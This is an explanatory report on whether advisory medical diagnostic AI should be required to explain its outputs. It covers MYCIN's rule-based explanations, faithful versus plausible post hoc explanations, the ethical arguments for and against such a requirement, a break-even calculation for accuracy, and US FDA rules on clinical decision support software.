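# Compulsory explanations in advisory diagnostic AI: what is required and what happens in clinical practice

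## Advisory diagnostic systems and what counts as an explanation

An advisory diagnostic system is software that takes in information about a patient and gives a clinician a suggested diagnosis, a ranked list of possible diagnoses or an estimate of risk. The clinician decides what to do with it. Researchers have built such systems since the 1960s. The early ones followed rules and tables that people had written, while many newer ones use machine learning models fitted to the records of past patients. These models can be accurate even when nobody can explain in medical terms why a particular patient got a particular result. Many authors therefore argue that an advisory system must give reasons for its output for every patient, and some laws require this. Whether the requirement is sensible depends a good deal on what "reasons" means, and people use the word in quite different ways.

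### Who makes the decision

Some diagnostic software leaves clinicians no decision to make about the finding. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the marketing of IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first authorised device to give a screening decision that no clinician has to interpret, according to Healio's *FDA allows marketing of IDx-DR artificial intelligence device for diabetic retinopathy detection* (2018). Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* lists two possible results. If the program detects more than mild disease, the patient should be referred to an eye specialist. If the result is negative, the patient should be screened again in 12 months. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office act on the result without re-reading the photograph, which many of them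 would not know how to do.

The American Medical Association's (AMA) classification of medical AI took effect in 2022 as part of the code set that describes medical services. The AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* defines assistive software as detecting relevant data without drawing conclusions, augmentative software as analysing or quantifying the data but still needing a physician's interpretation, and autonomous software as interpreting the data independently. Some software that the AMA classes as autonomous is still advisory in the sense that matters here, because a clinician makes the decision. The lowest of the three levels of autonomy in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* covers software that offers a diagnosis which a physician can contest and must act on before anything happens.

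*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter from the developers' own history of MYCIN, an early advisory program, argues that physicians need to understand why a consultant's recommendation is appropriate because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, also compared advisory systems to a human consultant, who must justify a conclusion to the physician in charge of the patient. Physicians also need explanations for a more practical reason, which arises when they try to use a number.

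### A patient with a 60% probability of pneumonia

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough. His temperature is 38.7 °C, his oxygen saturation is low at 91%, and his heart rate is normal. An advisory system uses these findings and his chest X-ray to estimate his probability of pneumonia at 60%. The average for patients in that department is 10%.

Suppose the physician has examined him but has not yet looked at the X-ray, and has put the probability at 40% based on the fever and low oxygen. How she should use the system's 60% depends on which findings produced it, and she cannot tell that from the number alone. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9 and 60% is 3 to 2, so the findings that went into the system raised the odds by a factor of 13.5. If all of that increase came from evidence independent of hers, such as the X-ray, she could multiply her own odds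 of 2 to 3 by 13.5 to get 9 to 1, or 90%. If it came from the same fever and oxygen reading, multiplying would count them twice, and the 60% is only a second opinion on evidence she already has.

Developers could put several things beside that number. The entries below are invented, like the patient.

| Beside the 60% | What it might look like for this man | The clinician's question |
|---|---|---|
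| Confidence range | 45% to 75% | How precise is the estimate? |
| Inputs used and missing | Temperature, oxygen, heart rate and X-ray used; no white cell count | What information went in, and what did not? |
| Feature attribution | X-ray +24 points, oxygen +18, temperature +12, heart rate −4 | Which findings moved the number, and by how much? |
| Heat map | Colour over the lower right lung on the X-ray | Which part of the image influenced the output? |
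| Similar past cases | Of the 20 most similar patients, 13 had pneumonia | What did patients like this one turn out to have? |
| Counterfactual | With oxygen at 97%, the output would be 38% | What change in the findings would alter the output? |
| Written rationale | "Fever, low oxygen and a shadow at the right base suggest pneumonia" | What argument leads from the findings to the diagnosis? |
| Guideline or source | A link to a guideline on diagnosing pneumonia | Does accepted medical knowledge support this? |

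The feature attribution divides the 50-point gap between the average patient and this one among the findings. SHAP is the best-known method for doing this. The counterfactual can give a different figure for the same finding. Here, raising the oxygen reading lowers the output by 22 points, while the attribution for oxygen is 18. The figures can differ because a counterfactual changes only one finding, while an attribution divides the whole gap among findings that may work together.

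Strictly, only some of these entries are case-level explanations, meaning accounts of why the system gave this output for this patient. The confidence range and the list of inputs concern this man, but neither gives a reason for the 60%. If the list showed that the X-ray had never reached the system, it might be all the physician needs to avoid counting the fever twice. A guideline can support the diagnosis even if the system did not use it to calculate the output. Similar past cases are the reason for the output if the model works by comparing each new patient with old ones, and otherwise are an illustration.

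System-level information is the same for every patient. It would include where the training records came from, how often the system was right in tests, and which groups of patients, such as children, were missing from its data. It would also include whether about six in ten of the test patients with an output near 60% really had pneumonia, which could matter a lot to our physician. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) compare this with laboratory tests. Doctors use blood tests whose chemistry they understand in general, even though they cannot explain any individual result. Amann and colleagues therefore distinguish understanding how a system reaches conclusions in general from knowing which features mattered in one prediction. They think general understanding may be enough for some uses, depending on the risk, while others will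 need both.

### Where an explanation comes from, and whether it is true

Some models are inherently interpretable, meaning they are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. An example would be a score that adds a fixed number of points for fever, low oxygen and age. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted findings and turns the total into a probability, is also interpretable if it uses few findings. With an opaque model, developers need a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Amann and colleagues expect explanations from inherently interpretable models to be more accurate in general, because a post hoc method only approximates what the model did. They also think interpretable models perform worse on many tasks, though they acknowledge that other researchers attribute this supposed trade-off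 to poor modelling.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the model's output. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can look plausible and still misrepresent what produced the output. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that separated high-risk from lower-risk patients very well on the basis of X-rays, but performed far worse outside the hospital. The model had picked up traces of the particular X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive-care patients, so its output depended on the machine and had little to do with how ill the patient was. If something similar produced the 60% in our example, a heat map over the lower right lung would look sensible but mislead the physician. The most useful information on the screen would be a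 note that the output rose because the image came from the portable machine, even though such a note would look absurd.

An explanation can be faithful to how the system reached its diagnosis even when the diagnosis is wrong. In the best case, the physician discovers the error by reading the explanation.

### MYCIN and its WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, was the first working medical advisory program that could give reasons for its advice. Shortliffe's *Computer-Based Medical Consultations* describes its task as assisting with "the selection of appropriate therapy for patients with infections". Choosing a drug requires knowing which organism is probably responsible, so much of the program's work was diagnostic.

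MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of rules acquired from experts. Each rule had an IF part, a THEN part, and a number for how strongly the IF part supported the THEN part. One rule says roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, by looking for rules that could settle it. The conditions of those rules became new goals, which led to further rules. When a rule needed a fact from outside the program, MYCIN asked the physician, so every question could be traced to a rule that used the answer.

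*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which a physician asked MYCIN to explain one of its questions. The question, its fifteenth, was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The physician typed WHY. The program replied that the answer would help determine the category of the organism, and printed the relevant rule. Three of the rule's conditions already held: the organism was gram-negative, it was rod-shaped, and it could grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had also not caught the infection in hospital, there would be strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria, many of which live in the gut. Typing WHY again moved the explanation one step up the chain of rules, to a rule that used the category to work out the organism's identity.

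HOW went in the other direction. The physician asked how the program had established the condition about oxygen. MYCIN displayed the rule it had applied, which gave 0.8 for an organism that can grow with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that grows only without it. When the physician asked HOW about the staining result, the reply was "You said so", with the number of the question where the physician had entered it.

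MYCIN did this without a separate theory of explanation. During each consultation it kept what the developers called a history tree, a record of each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, whether each had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. The WHY command moved up the tree, and HOW moved down it. The record of failures also let a physician ask afterwards why the program had ruled out, say, streptococcus. Translating the rules into English was easy because the developers had composed them all from about 60 standard elements, each with its own template. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* traces the feature to a debugging aid, a RULE command that Edward Shortliffe had added to see the current rule in programming code. At a weekly meeting the group realised that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. Randall Davis later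 turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

These explanations were faithful almost by design, since the text on the screen was a translation of the rule that had run. But they explained less than they seem to. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, discovered this when he tried to teach medical students with the rules. One rule barred the program from prescribing tetracycline to a patient under eight, but the program did not contain the medical reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN also often considered one hypothesis before another because somebody had entered the rules in that order. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, regarded MYCIN's answers as an accurate description of a portion of its reasoning, which seems fair.

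MYCIN's explanations were faithful, but nobody found out whether they improved anyone's decisions. The system never entered routine patient care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the project's history, attributes this mostly to mundane obstacles. A full consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour, and physicians had to type in laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. The developers were convinced that explanation was crucial to acceptance, but they conceded that only controlled studies in a clinic could prove it made a difference.

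### Why a neural network has no such chain

Rule-based programs did not spread through medicine. Schwartz and colleagues judged that even a single major field such as internal medicine was too broad to capture in rules, and that rules interfered with one another unpredictably as their number grew. Other programs matched a patient's findings against stored profiles of diseases. These often performed impressively but could not explain to a physician how they had reached a conclusion, even though they did not use neural networks.

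A neural network makes the difficulty much worse. For our patient, it would turn the X-ray into a grid of numbers, multiply them by weights, add up the results, pass the sums through a simple function, and repeat this over many layers to produce a single number, 0.60. The weights are set by training, and there may be millions of them. A printout of every step would be completely faithful to the calculation but useless to a physician, because no line would correspond to a statement such as "the organism is rod-shaped". MYCIN's steps were readable because people had written them in clinical terms before the program ran. With a network, somebody has to construct a readable account afterwards and then show that it is faithful.

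Language models have brought back written explanations that look much like MYCIN's. But a language model's rationale is also the output of a neural network, and even a well-written one may not describe the calculation that led to the diagnosis.

### Three senses of "compulsory"

When people call explanations compulsory, they may mean that a sound argument requires them, that a law requires them, or that users will not work with a system that lacks them. Schwartz and colleagues used the first sense when they called it unreasonable for a physician to rely on a program that gave no explanation. Theirs is a claim about good practice and does not depend on medical device law. On the legal sense, Amann and colleagues found in 2020 that both the FDA's position and the European Union's device regulation were rather vague, with demands for transparency but no specific duty to explain. The third sense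 can be investigated by asking users, as a 1981 survey of physicians did. In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey put the ability to explain decisions first among the features those physicians rated most important.

The different senses of "explanation" are easy to confuse, partly because what is required depends on why an explanation is demanded. Under the argument from responsibility, physicians seem to need a faithful account of the individual case, since they can hardly answer for a decision by relying on a false account. System-level information might be enough to comply with a law. Physicians who ask for "an explanation" may want any of the eight entries in the table, and might be content with one that is plausible but wrong.

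## Arguments for and against requiring an explanation in every case

Ethicists disagree about whether explanations should be compulsory. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviews 44 papers on whether AI-based decision support systems (AI-DSS) must be explainable. Seventeen argue that such systems must either be inherently interpretable or come with post hoc explanations. The other 27 reject this as a general rule, although ten of them accept that some circumstances may call for an explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 papers and finds no consensus and no trend over time.

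These counts probably overstate the disagreement between the two camps. Many opponents of the requirement still want proof of accuracy and information about the system as a whole, such as which data the developers used and what biases to expect. Most of the disagreement is about explanations of individual cases. Freyer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily compare the levels of explanation that different authors had in mind.

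### Answering for a decision

One argument for the requirement starts from responsibility, as the MYCIN developers did. It can run as follows:

1. A clinician must be able to justify a decision to the patient, to colleagues and perhaps to a court.
2. Justifying a decision means giving the reasons for it.
3. If the decision rests on a system's advice, the reasons behind the advice are among the reasons for the decision.
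4. So the clinician needs the reasons behind the advice.

Freyer and colleagues attribute to Adams the view that giving reasons is a precondition of accountability in medicine. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) set out the cases for and against explainable AI in intensive care. In the case for it, they ask how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they do not fully understand.

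The third premise is the weak one. A physician who treats our 71-year-old for pneumonia can cite his fever, his low oxygen and a shadow she saw on the X-ray herself. She can add that the system put the probability at 60%, and that about six in ten test patients with that output had pneumonia. She can say all this without knowing why the system gave that figure. Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplained advice to clinical practice guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors routinely weigh them alongside everything else they know. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor can ask an expert panel for its reasons.

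McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, argue that a defensible decision depends on much more than the advice. In one of their examples, a tool analyses biological signals to predict whether patients are ready to leave hospital, and it gives two patients the same result. One lives in the city centre and has private insurance. The other lives in a rural area, is underinsured and tends not to seek care when he needs it. A wrong prediction would be more dangerous for the rural patient, and a court might expect the clinician to have considered this. An explanation of the prediction would not have helped the clinician do so, because the tool's inputs did not include these facts about the patients.

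These replies are strongest when the clinician has evidence of her own. Suppose instead that our physician sees nothing wrong on the X-ray, and the system's output depends on something in the image that she cannot see. Her main reason for treating the patient would then be the system's record in tests, and whether that is a good enough reason is much harder to settle.

### Taking advice or leaving it whole

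A physician can accept part of a colleague's advice. She might agree that the X-ray looks suspicious, but know that this patient's oxygen is always low because of an old lung disease. To do the same with a system, she has to know how each finding affected the output. On this argument, without reasons she can only accept or reject the advice as a whole. Amann and colleagues similarly say that explanations let physicians adapt a recommendation to the individual. They also cite a warning by Grote and a co-author that doctors may follow an opaque system dogmatically because they fear blame for departing from it.

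"Only" is too strong, because a physician can give a number some weight without knowing the reasons for it. Our physician, who began at 40%, should probably end up somewhere between 40% and 60% if the system used the same evidence as she did, and at 90% if its evidence was independent. She needs to know which is true only if it would change her treatment. If she gives antibiotics to anyone above 30%, she would prescribe them either way, but if her threshold is 70%, she would prescribe them only if the system's evidence was independent.

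From a list of inputs, she would learn that the system had used the fever and the oxygen reading as well as the X-ray, but not how much each contributed. So this argument is a reason to show a feature attribution, provided the attribution is faithful. It applies only to patients near a decision threshold, and many patients are not near one.

Freyer and colleagues describe another way to handle disagreement with a system, Kempt and Nagel's proposal that the clinician should ask another clinician for a second opinion. In later work, Kempt and colleagues argue that a clinician must take a beneficial system's advice into account but may responsibly reject it if she gives her own reasons.

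### Errors and the patients they fall on

Even if a validation study shows that a system is right for 90% of patients, it cannot show which future patients will be in the other 10%. A doctor has a duty not to harm the patient she is treating. Amann and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not enough, and that the doctor needs an explanation to judge whether the output for that patient is wrong.

They concede, however, that explanations are likely to help mostly with systematic errors, which follow a pattern, such as poor performance on a group missing from the training data. Random errors are much harder to identify. Suppose the system mistook an old scar on our patient's lung for pneumonia. The heat map would cover the scar, just as it would have covered a real pneumonia, and the physician would learn little beyond where to look again. An explanation would help her more if a nurse had typed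 his oxygen as 71% instead of 91%. A feature attribution showing a very large contribution from oxygen would lead her straight to the mistake, but so would a plain list of the inputs.

The best examples of explanations exposing errors come from research rather than clinical practice. Abgrall and colleagues describe two. In the first, a model by Deasy and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of recorded variables, and one strong predictor was a visit from a priest. If a hospital changed how it arranged these visits, the model's estimates could become wrong even though its patients were no more or less ill. In the second, DeGrave and colleagues studied models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They used heat maps and artificially altered images to show that some of the models relied on the patient's position, or on the letter "R" that marks the right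 side of the image.

Researchers found these faults by studying the models, without having to show clinicians an explanation for every patient. The examples therefore support using explanations in development and auditing. Some opponents of a general requirement accept this. According to Freyer and colleagues, Theunissen and Browning see value in explanations during development but want regular audits once a system is in use.

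System-level information can also help with an individual patient. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data, as she would with the participants in a drug trial. If the data included almost nobody over 80, she has grounds to doubt the output for a 90-year-old before reading any explanation.

### Consent and liability

Patients can consent to treatment only if they understand what it involves and what the risks are. One argument for requiring explanations is that a doctor who relied on an opaque system cannot properly explain how she reached her diagnosis, so the patient's consent is defective. Amann and colleagues add that a patient who later found out that such a system was used could justifiably ask for an explanation that the doctor could not give. They also worry that a system designed around survival may be wrong for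 a patient who cares more about reducing suffering, and that he cannot object to a priority he does not know about.

They ask doctors to disclose fairly little, though. They compare it to consent for an MRI scan, where a patient needs to know the core principles and the risks but not every detail. For an opaque system, they want doctors to be able to explain at least what goes in, what comes out and how the system learned from examples. All of this is information about the system as a whole, as is the fact that the developers aimed at survival.

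Blackman and Veerapen reply that unexplained diagnoses are common in medicine. An idiopathic disease has no known cause, and doctors reach a diagnosis of exclusion by ruling out other conditions. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. They found no literature claiming that such patients cannot consent to treatment.

They also argue that, when the system recommends a treatment, a clinician with other knowledge to draw on can explain her own reasoning to the patient, and a clinician without it could not assess the system's explanation anyway. The second claim seems hasty, because a clinician with no opinion about the right treatment could still notice that the explanation refers to an operation the patient never had.

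The argument from liability is that a doctor may have to defend herself in court for following bad advice or overriding good advice, and cannot do so in either case without the system's reasons. McCradden and Stedman answer that the legal standard is what a similarly situated doctor with similar resources would have done. They doubt that courts will consider only whether the tool was accurate and whether the doctor followed it, and they advise doctors to record their own reasons carefully. Their advice is sensible, but it rests partly on a prediction about how courts will rule, and they acknowledge that courts have yet to establish a standard of care for particular AI tools. Amann and colleagues cite legal scholars who expect contract and negligence law to make explanations necessary in practice.

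### The double-standard argument

The most prominent argument against the requirement is that it would hold AI to a standard that the rest of medicine does not meet. Freyer and colleagues trace this argument to an article that Alex John London published in 2019. Psychiatrists, for example, prescribe lithium to stabilise mood because they have evidence that it works, although nobody is sure how. On London's argument, evidence of accuracy should likewise be enough for an advisory system, without an explanation.

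Explaining how lithium works, however, is different from explaining why a particular patient should take it. A psychiatrist who cannot explain how the drug works can still say that she chose it because this patient has had several manic episodes. A case-level explanation gives this kind of reason. The comparison with lithium is therefore a good reply to anyone who wants a full account of a model's inner workings, but a weaker one to someone who wants to know why the output for this man was 60%.

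Comparing AI with doctors' own judgement avoids this problem. Abgrall and colleagues note that decisions about whom to admit to intensive care often involve intuition or hidden biases that doctors cannot explain. According to Freyer and colleagues, defenders of the requirement respond that clinicians can still provide some useful information about their decisions. That is true, but a doctor's account of her own intuition may also be plausible without reflecting how she actually decided.

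Some defenders also argue that evidence about AI is more likely to mislead than evidence about drugs. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, for example, but the Mount Sinai model's accuracy depended on which X-ray machine the hospital used. The natural remedy would be to test the system in more hospitals. An explanation might reveal the problem sooner, but it could not prove that the system works at another hospital.

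### Reliability without explanation

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general defence of opaque systems. Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma apply this to computers as "computational reliabilism". On this view, a doctor may trust an algorithm's output without being able to follow its steps if there is good evidence, from outside the algorithm, that it is reliable.

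They also argue that explanations cannot serve this purpose instead. An opaque program might classify skin lesions, and a second program might explain its results in terms of the size, shape and colour of a mole. The doctor sees an appealing picture or decision tree, but she has no clear reason to believe that it represents what happened inside the first program. The second program is also an algorithm and may be just as opaque, so the same problem arises for it.

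This is a good objection to trusting an explanation merely because it looks right, but it proves less than Durán and Jongsma suggest. They hold that an opaque program deserves trust if it is demonstrably reliable. An explainer could meet the same standard if researchers tested it and found its explanations faithful, though whether any explainer has passed such tests is an empirical question. The objection also hardly applies to a simple score that adds points for fever and low oxygen, because the score needs no second program to explain it.

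Durán and Jongsma consider reliability necessary but not sufficient to justify treatment, because a physician who has good reason to believe a diagnosis must still deliberate about what to do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of their arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. They start from this difference between being justified in believing a diagnosis and being justified in acting on it. Our patient's physician would know from a reliable estimate of 60% how likely he is to have pneumonia, but she would still have to find out whether he should go into hospital and whether he wants to.

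### False assurance

Some critics think that post hoc explanations can do harm. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports on a paper by Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues, who stress that the explanation only approximates the black box that makes the predictions. The critics also argue that clinicians tend to mistake the approximation for the real reasons and become more confident without having better grounds, so requiring explanations would spread false confidence.

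McCradden and Stedman make a similar argument, drawing on a 2021 paper by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam about the "false hope" of current explanation methods. When a heat map highlights the area that a doctor would have looked at, she naturally assumes that the model reasoned as she would, but it may not have. Abgrall and colleagues say that a heat map can show where a model is "looking", but not what it "sees". They also report that clinicians seem less able to catch major errors when a model comes with explanations, perhaps because they have too much to read.

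*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (Hastings Center Report) replies that even an approximate explanation can be useful. It claims that approximations can improve users' working understanding of a system, increase the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The general point is reasonable, since medicine routinely relies on simplified accounts of the body. But people usually know roughly where a good simplification stops being accurate, and a clinician looking at a heat map generally does not. The claim about accuracy needs experimental support. The claim about justification is more doubtful, because an approximation that is wrong for a particular patient gives the clinician a bad justification, even if she offers it sincerely.

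### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, drew a different conclusion from the weaknesses of post hoc explanations. In a 2019 paper, she argued that developers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She considers approximate explanations dangerous in such decisions and, according to Amann and colleagues, believes that well-built interpretable models are no less accurate. If she is right on both points, a hospital can avoid that danger without losing accuracy by requiring a model that people can follow.

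Rudin therefore shares the critics' view of the evidence on post hoc explanations but disagrees with them about what to do. Freyer and colleagues found the same split in the ethics papers, where three of the 17 in favour of a requirement accept only inherently interpretable models.

The accuracy claim matters most here. If an interpretable model is less accurate, more patients get the wrong diagnosis, which is why some critics have called the preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice". Blackman and Veerapen argue mathematically that requiring interpretability cannot raise the best achievable accuracy and may lower it. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, and the best member of a subset cannot be better than the best member of the whole set. This is correct, but it does not establish how large the loss of accuracy is, or whether there is any. It also compares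 the best models that could exist, while a hospital has to choose between existing ones. And it does not apply to a post hoc explanation, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

Amann and colleagues are not persuaded by either of Rudin's claims, but how much accuracy is lost by using a short formula instead of a network probably depends on the type of data. For our patient's temperature, oxygen and heart rate, a short formula might be nearly as accurate as a network. It is harder to imagine a short formula for the raw X-ray.

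Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, even if it means some loss of accuracy. One reason they give, in an earlier version of the paper, is that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. Designers then have a reason to prefer interpretable systems too, since an accurate system cannot help patients if their doctors ignore it. Patients may not share this preference. Abgrall and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public put accuracy ahead of explanation in medical scenarios such as diagnosing a stroke.

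### When the need depends on the task

Mamalakis, de Vareilles and colleagues (2024), in *The Explanation Necessity for Healthcare AI*, reject a single rule for all systems. They propose that developers first measure how much human experts disagree about the task. Two groups of two to four observers judge the same cases, one group with the same level of experience and the other with different levels. For each group, the developers calculate kappa, a standard measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They then subtract kappa from 1 to get a disagreement score.

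| Class of task | Disagreement, same experience | Disagreement, different experience | Explanation needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explainable | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | None | Outlining organs on an abdominal CT scan |
| Semi-explainable | 0.06 to 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.20 | Case-level | Some classification of disease from two-dimensional images |
| Non-explainable | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.30 | Case-level and whole-model | Early detection of ovarian cancer |
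| New-patterns discovery | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.40 | Both, plus checks on any new pattern | Early diagnosis of sepsis |

The names are confusing because "non-explainable" tasks are among those that need the most explanation. Mamalakis and colleagues also consider how complex the data are. A task that uses a single flat image tends to fall in the upper rows, while one that combines several kinds of data or follows a patient over time tends to fall in the lower rows. If the measures suggest different classes, another expert decides. If the experts' agreement falls below 0.60, the researchers treat their labels as too unreliable to use, and they would raise that minimum to as much as 0.95 for high-risk decisions.

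Suppose equally experienced radiologists agreed about pneumonia with a kappa of 0.80. Their disagreement score would be 0.20, which would put our system in the third row. The physician would need a case-level explanation and an account of how the model behaves across all patients.

It makes sense to ask for less explanation where any competent person can see whether the output is right. But where experts disagree about a diagnosis, they are also likely to disagree about whether an explanation of it is any good, so explanations are hardest to check where the framework requires them most strongly. The thresholds also come from conventions for interpreting kappa, and Mamalakis and colleagues do not test whether applying the thresholds improves anyone's decisions.

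Freyer and colleagues would make the requirement depend on the risk of the decision, the degree of automation and the patient's values. They also describe an argument by Kempt and colleagues that regions with few specialists could justifiably accept less explanation, because the alternative may be no expert opinion.

### A break-even condition for accuracy

Many of these arguments assume that explanations help clinicians catch errors without doing much harm elsewhere. The arithmetic below, which is original to this report, shows what must be true for that assumption to hold.

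Suppose a system's advice is right with probability *a*. Even without an explanation, clinicians will correct some of the wrong advice and overturn some of the right advice. Let *c* be the additional share of wrong advice that they correct when they have an explanation, and *o* the additional share of right advice that they overturn. The explanation increases the share of correct final diagnoses by (1 − *a*) × *c* and reduces it by *a* × *o*. So it improves accuracy only if

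(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *o*

A system that is right for 90% of 1,000 patients gives 900 right suggestions and 100 wrong ones. If an explanation helps clinicians correct another 40% of the wrong suggestions, 40 more patients get the right diagnosis. But if it also leads clinicians to overturn another 40 right suggestions, or about 4.4% of them, there is no net benefit. The next table keeps the 40% figure and varies the system's accuracy.

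| Accuracy of the advice | Wrong suggestions per 1,000 | Additional errors corrected | Right suggestions per 1,000 | Share of right advice overturned at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 120 | 700 | 17.1% |
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 800 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 900 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 950 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 990 | 0.4% |

The more accurate the system, the harder it is for an explanation to improve the results, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct suggestions that clinicians might wrongly reject. This is a bigger problem for a rule that applies to every patient than for a selective one. A system that is right for 90% of patients overall might be right for only 70% of those aged over 80. For these older patients, clinicians could overturn another 17% of the correct suggestions before the benefit disappeared.

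Some mistakes do more harm than others. If each corrected error prevents five times as much harm as each overturned suggestion causes, the limit at 90% accuracy rises from 4.4% to about 22%. A missed pneumonia may well be five times worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, so weighting mistakes by harm can reverse the answer.

The condition also shows how a bad explanation could improve accuracy. Suppose it only makes clinicians trust the AI more, so that they overturn 45 fewer of the 900 right suggestions and correct 30 fewer of the 100 wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 15 patients in 1,000, although the clinicians have become worse at spotting errors. An unfaithful explanation could do this as well as a faithful one. Experiments therefore have to report results separately for right and wrong advice, because overall accuracy alone cannot show whether an explanation led to appropriate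 reliance.

### Consent, accountability and learning

An explanation that changed no diagnoses would have no value under this condition, but a patient might still want to know why his doctor believes he has pneumonia, even if the answer makes no difference to his treatment. How much weight this deserves is an ethical question, which we cannot settle by measuring accuracy.

Accountability can also be a reason to require explanations, even when they leave accuracy unchanged. If a patient is harmed, an investigator will want to know what produced the output. The explanation must be faithful, because one that is merely plausible could lead the investigator to blame the wrong person. But the hospital could store a record for investigators, as MYCIN stored its history tree, without showing an explanation during every consultation.

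Finally, explanations may help people to learn from a system. *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, an editorial, summarises an argument by Pierce and colleagues that accuracy is enough for treating the current patient, and that the best reason to want a scientific or causal explanation is to improve care for future patients. Amann and colleagues hope that clinicians will report a system's failures to its developers. Blackman and Veerapen reply that researchers can look for new patterns by comparing a black box's inputs with its outputs, and that any pattern they find may be only a correlation. Either way, researchers could do this work on stored records, so learning more about a disease is a weak reason to show a physician an explanation while she is deciding how to treat our 71-year-old.

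## United States rules: letting the clinician review the basis of a recommendation

United States law comes close to requiring explanations from advisory systems, but only from developers who want to keep their software out of medical device regulation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore out of the FDA's oversight. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, software must meet all four of these criteria:

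1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
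4. Its purpose is also to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

Software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals is a device.

### Explanation as the price of exemption

The last criterion, the review criterion, concerns explanation but does not require anyone to provide one. A developer who does not want to disclose the basis of a program's advice can still sell the program as a device, but must then meet the FDA's device rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, distinguishes "device" decision support, which the FDA regulates as a medical device, from "non-device" decision support, which it does not.

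In effect, Congress accepted explanation as a substitute for official review. The FDA does not examine exempt software before it goes on sale, so patients depend on clinicians to check the reasons for its recommendations. Durán and Jongsma would instead base trust on evidence that the software is reliable. The exemption makes sense only if clinicians who can see the basis of bad advice usually notice that it is bad.

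Congress excluded software in the highest-risk class of devices from the exemption. It also allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to withdraw the exemption from a particular function, after a comment period, if the Secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The review criterion concerns the software's purpose, so a program could meet it even if busy clinicians never opened the explanation and no one's decisions improved. It is less clear whether the explanation must be faithful. The natural reading is that "the basis" means the real basis, so a list of reasons unrelated to the output would not qualify, even if it looked sensible.

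### What the FDA recommends showing

The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected text on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the review criterion in another way if the clinician can still review the basis of the advice. The FDA's recommendations can be summarized as six items.

| Item | What the developer should provide | Where | Level |
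|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The purpose, the intended users and the intended patients | Software or labelling | System |
| Inputs | The medical information required, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it must be | Software or labelling | System |
| Method | A plain-language summary of the general approach, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning | Software or labelling | System |
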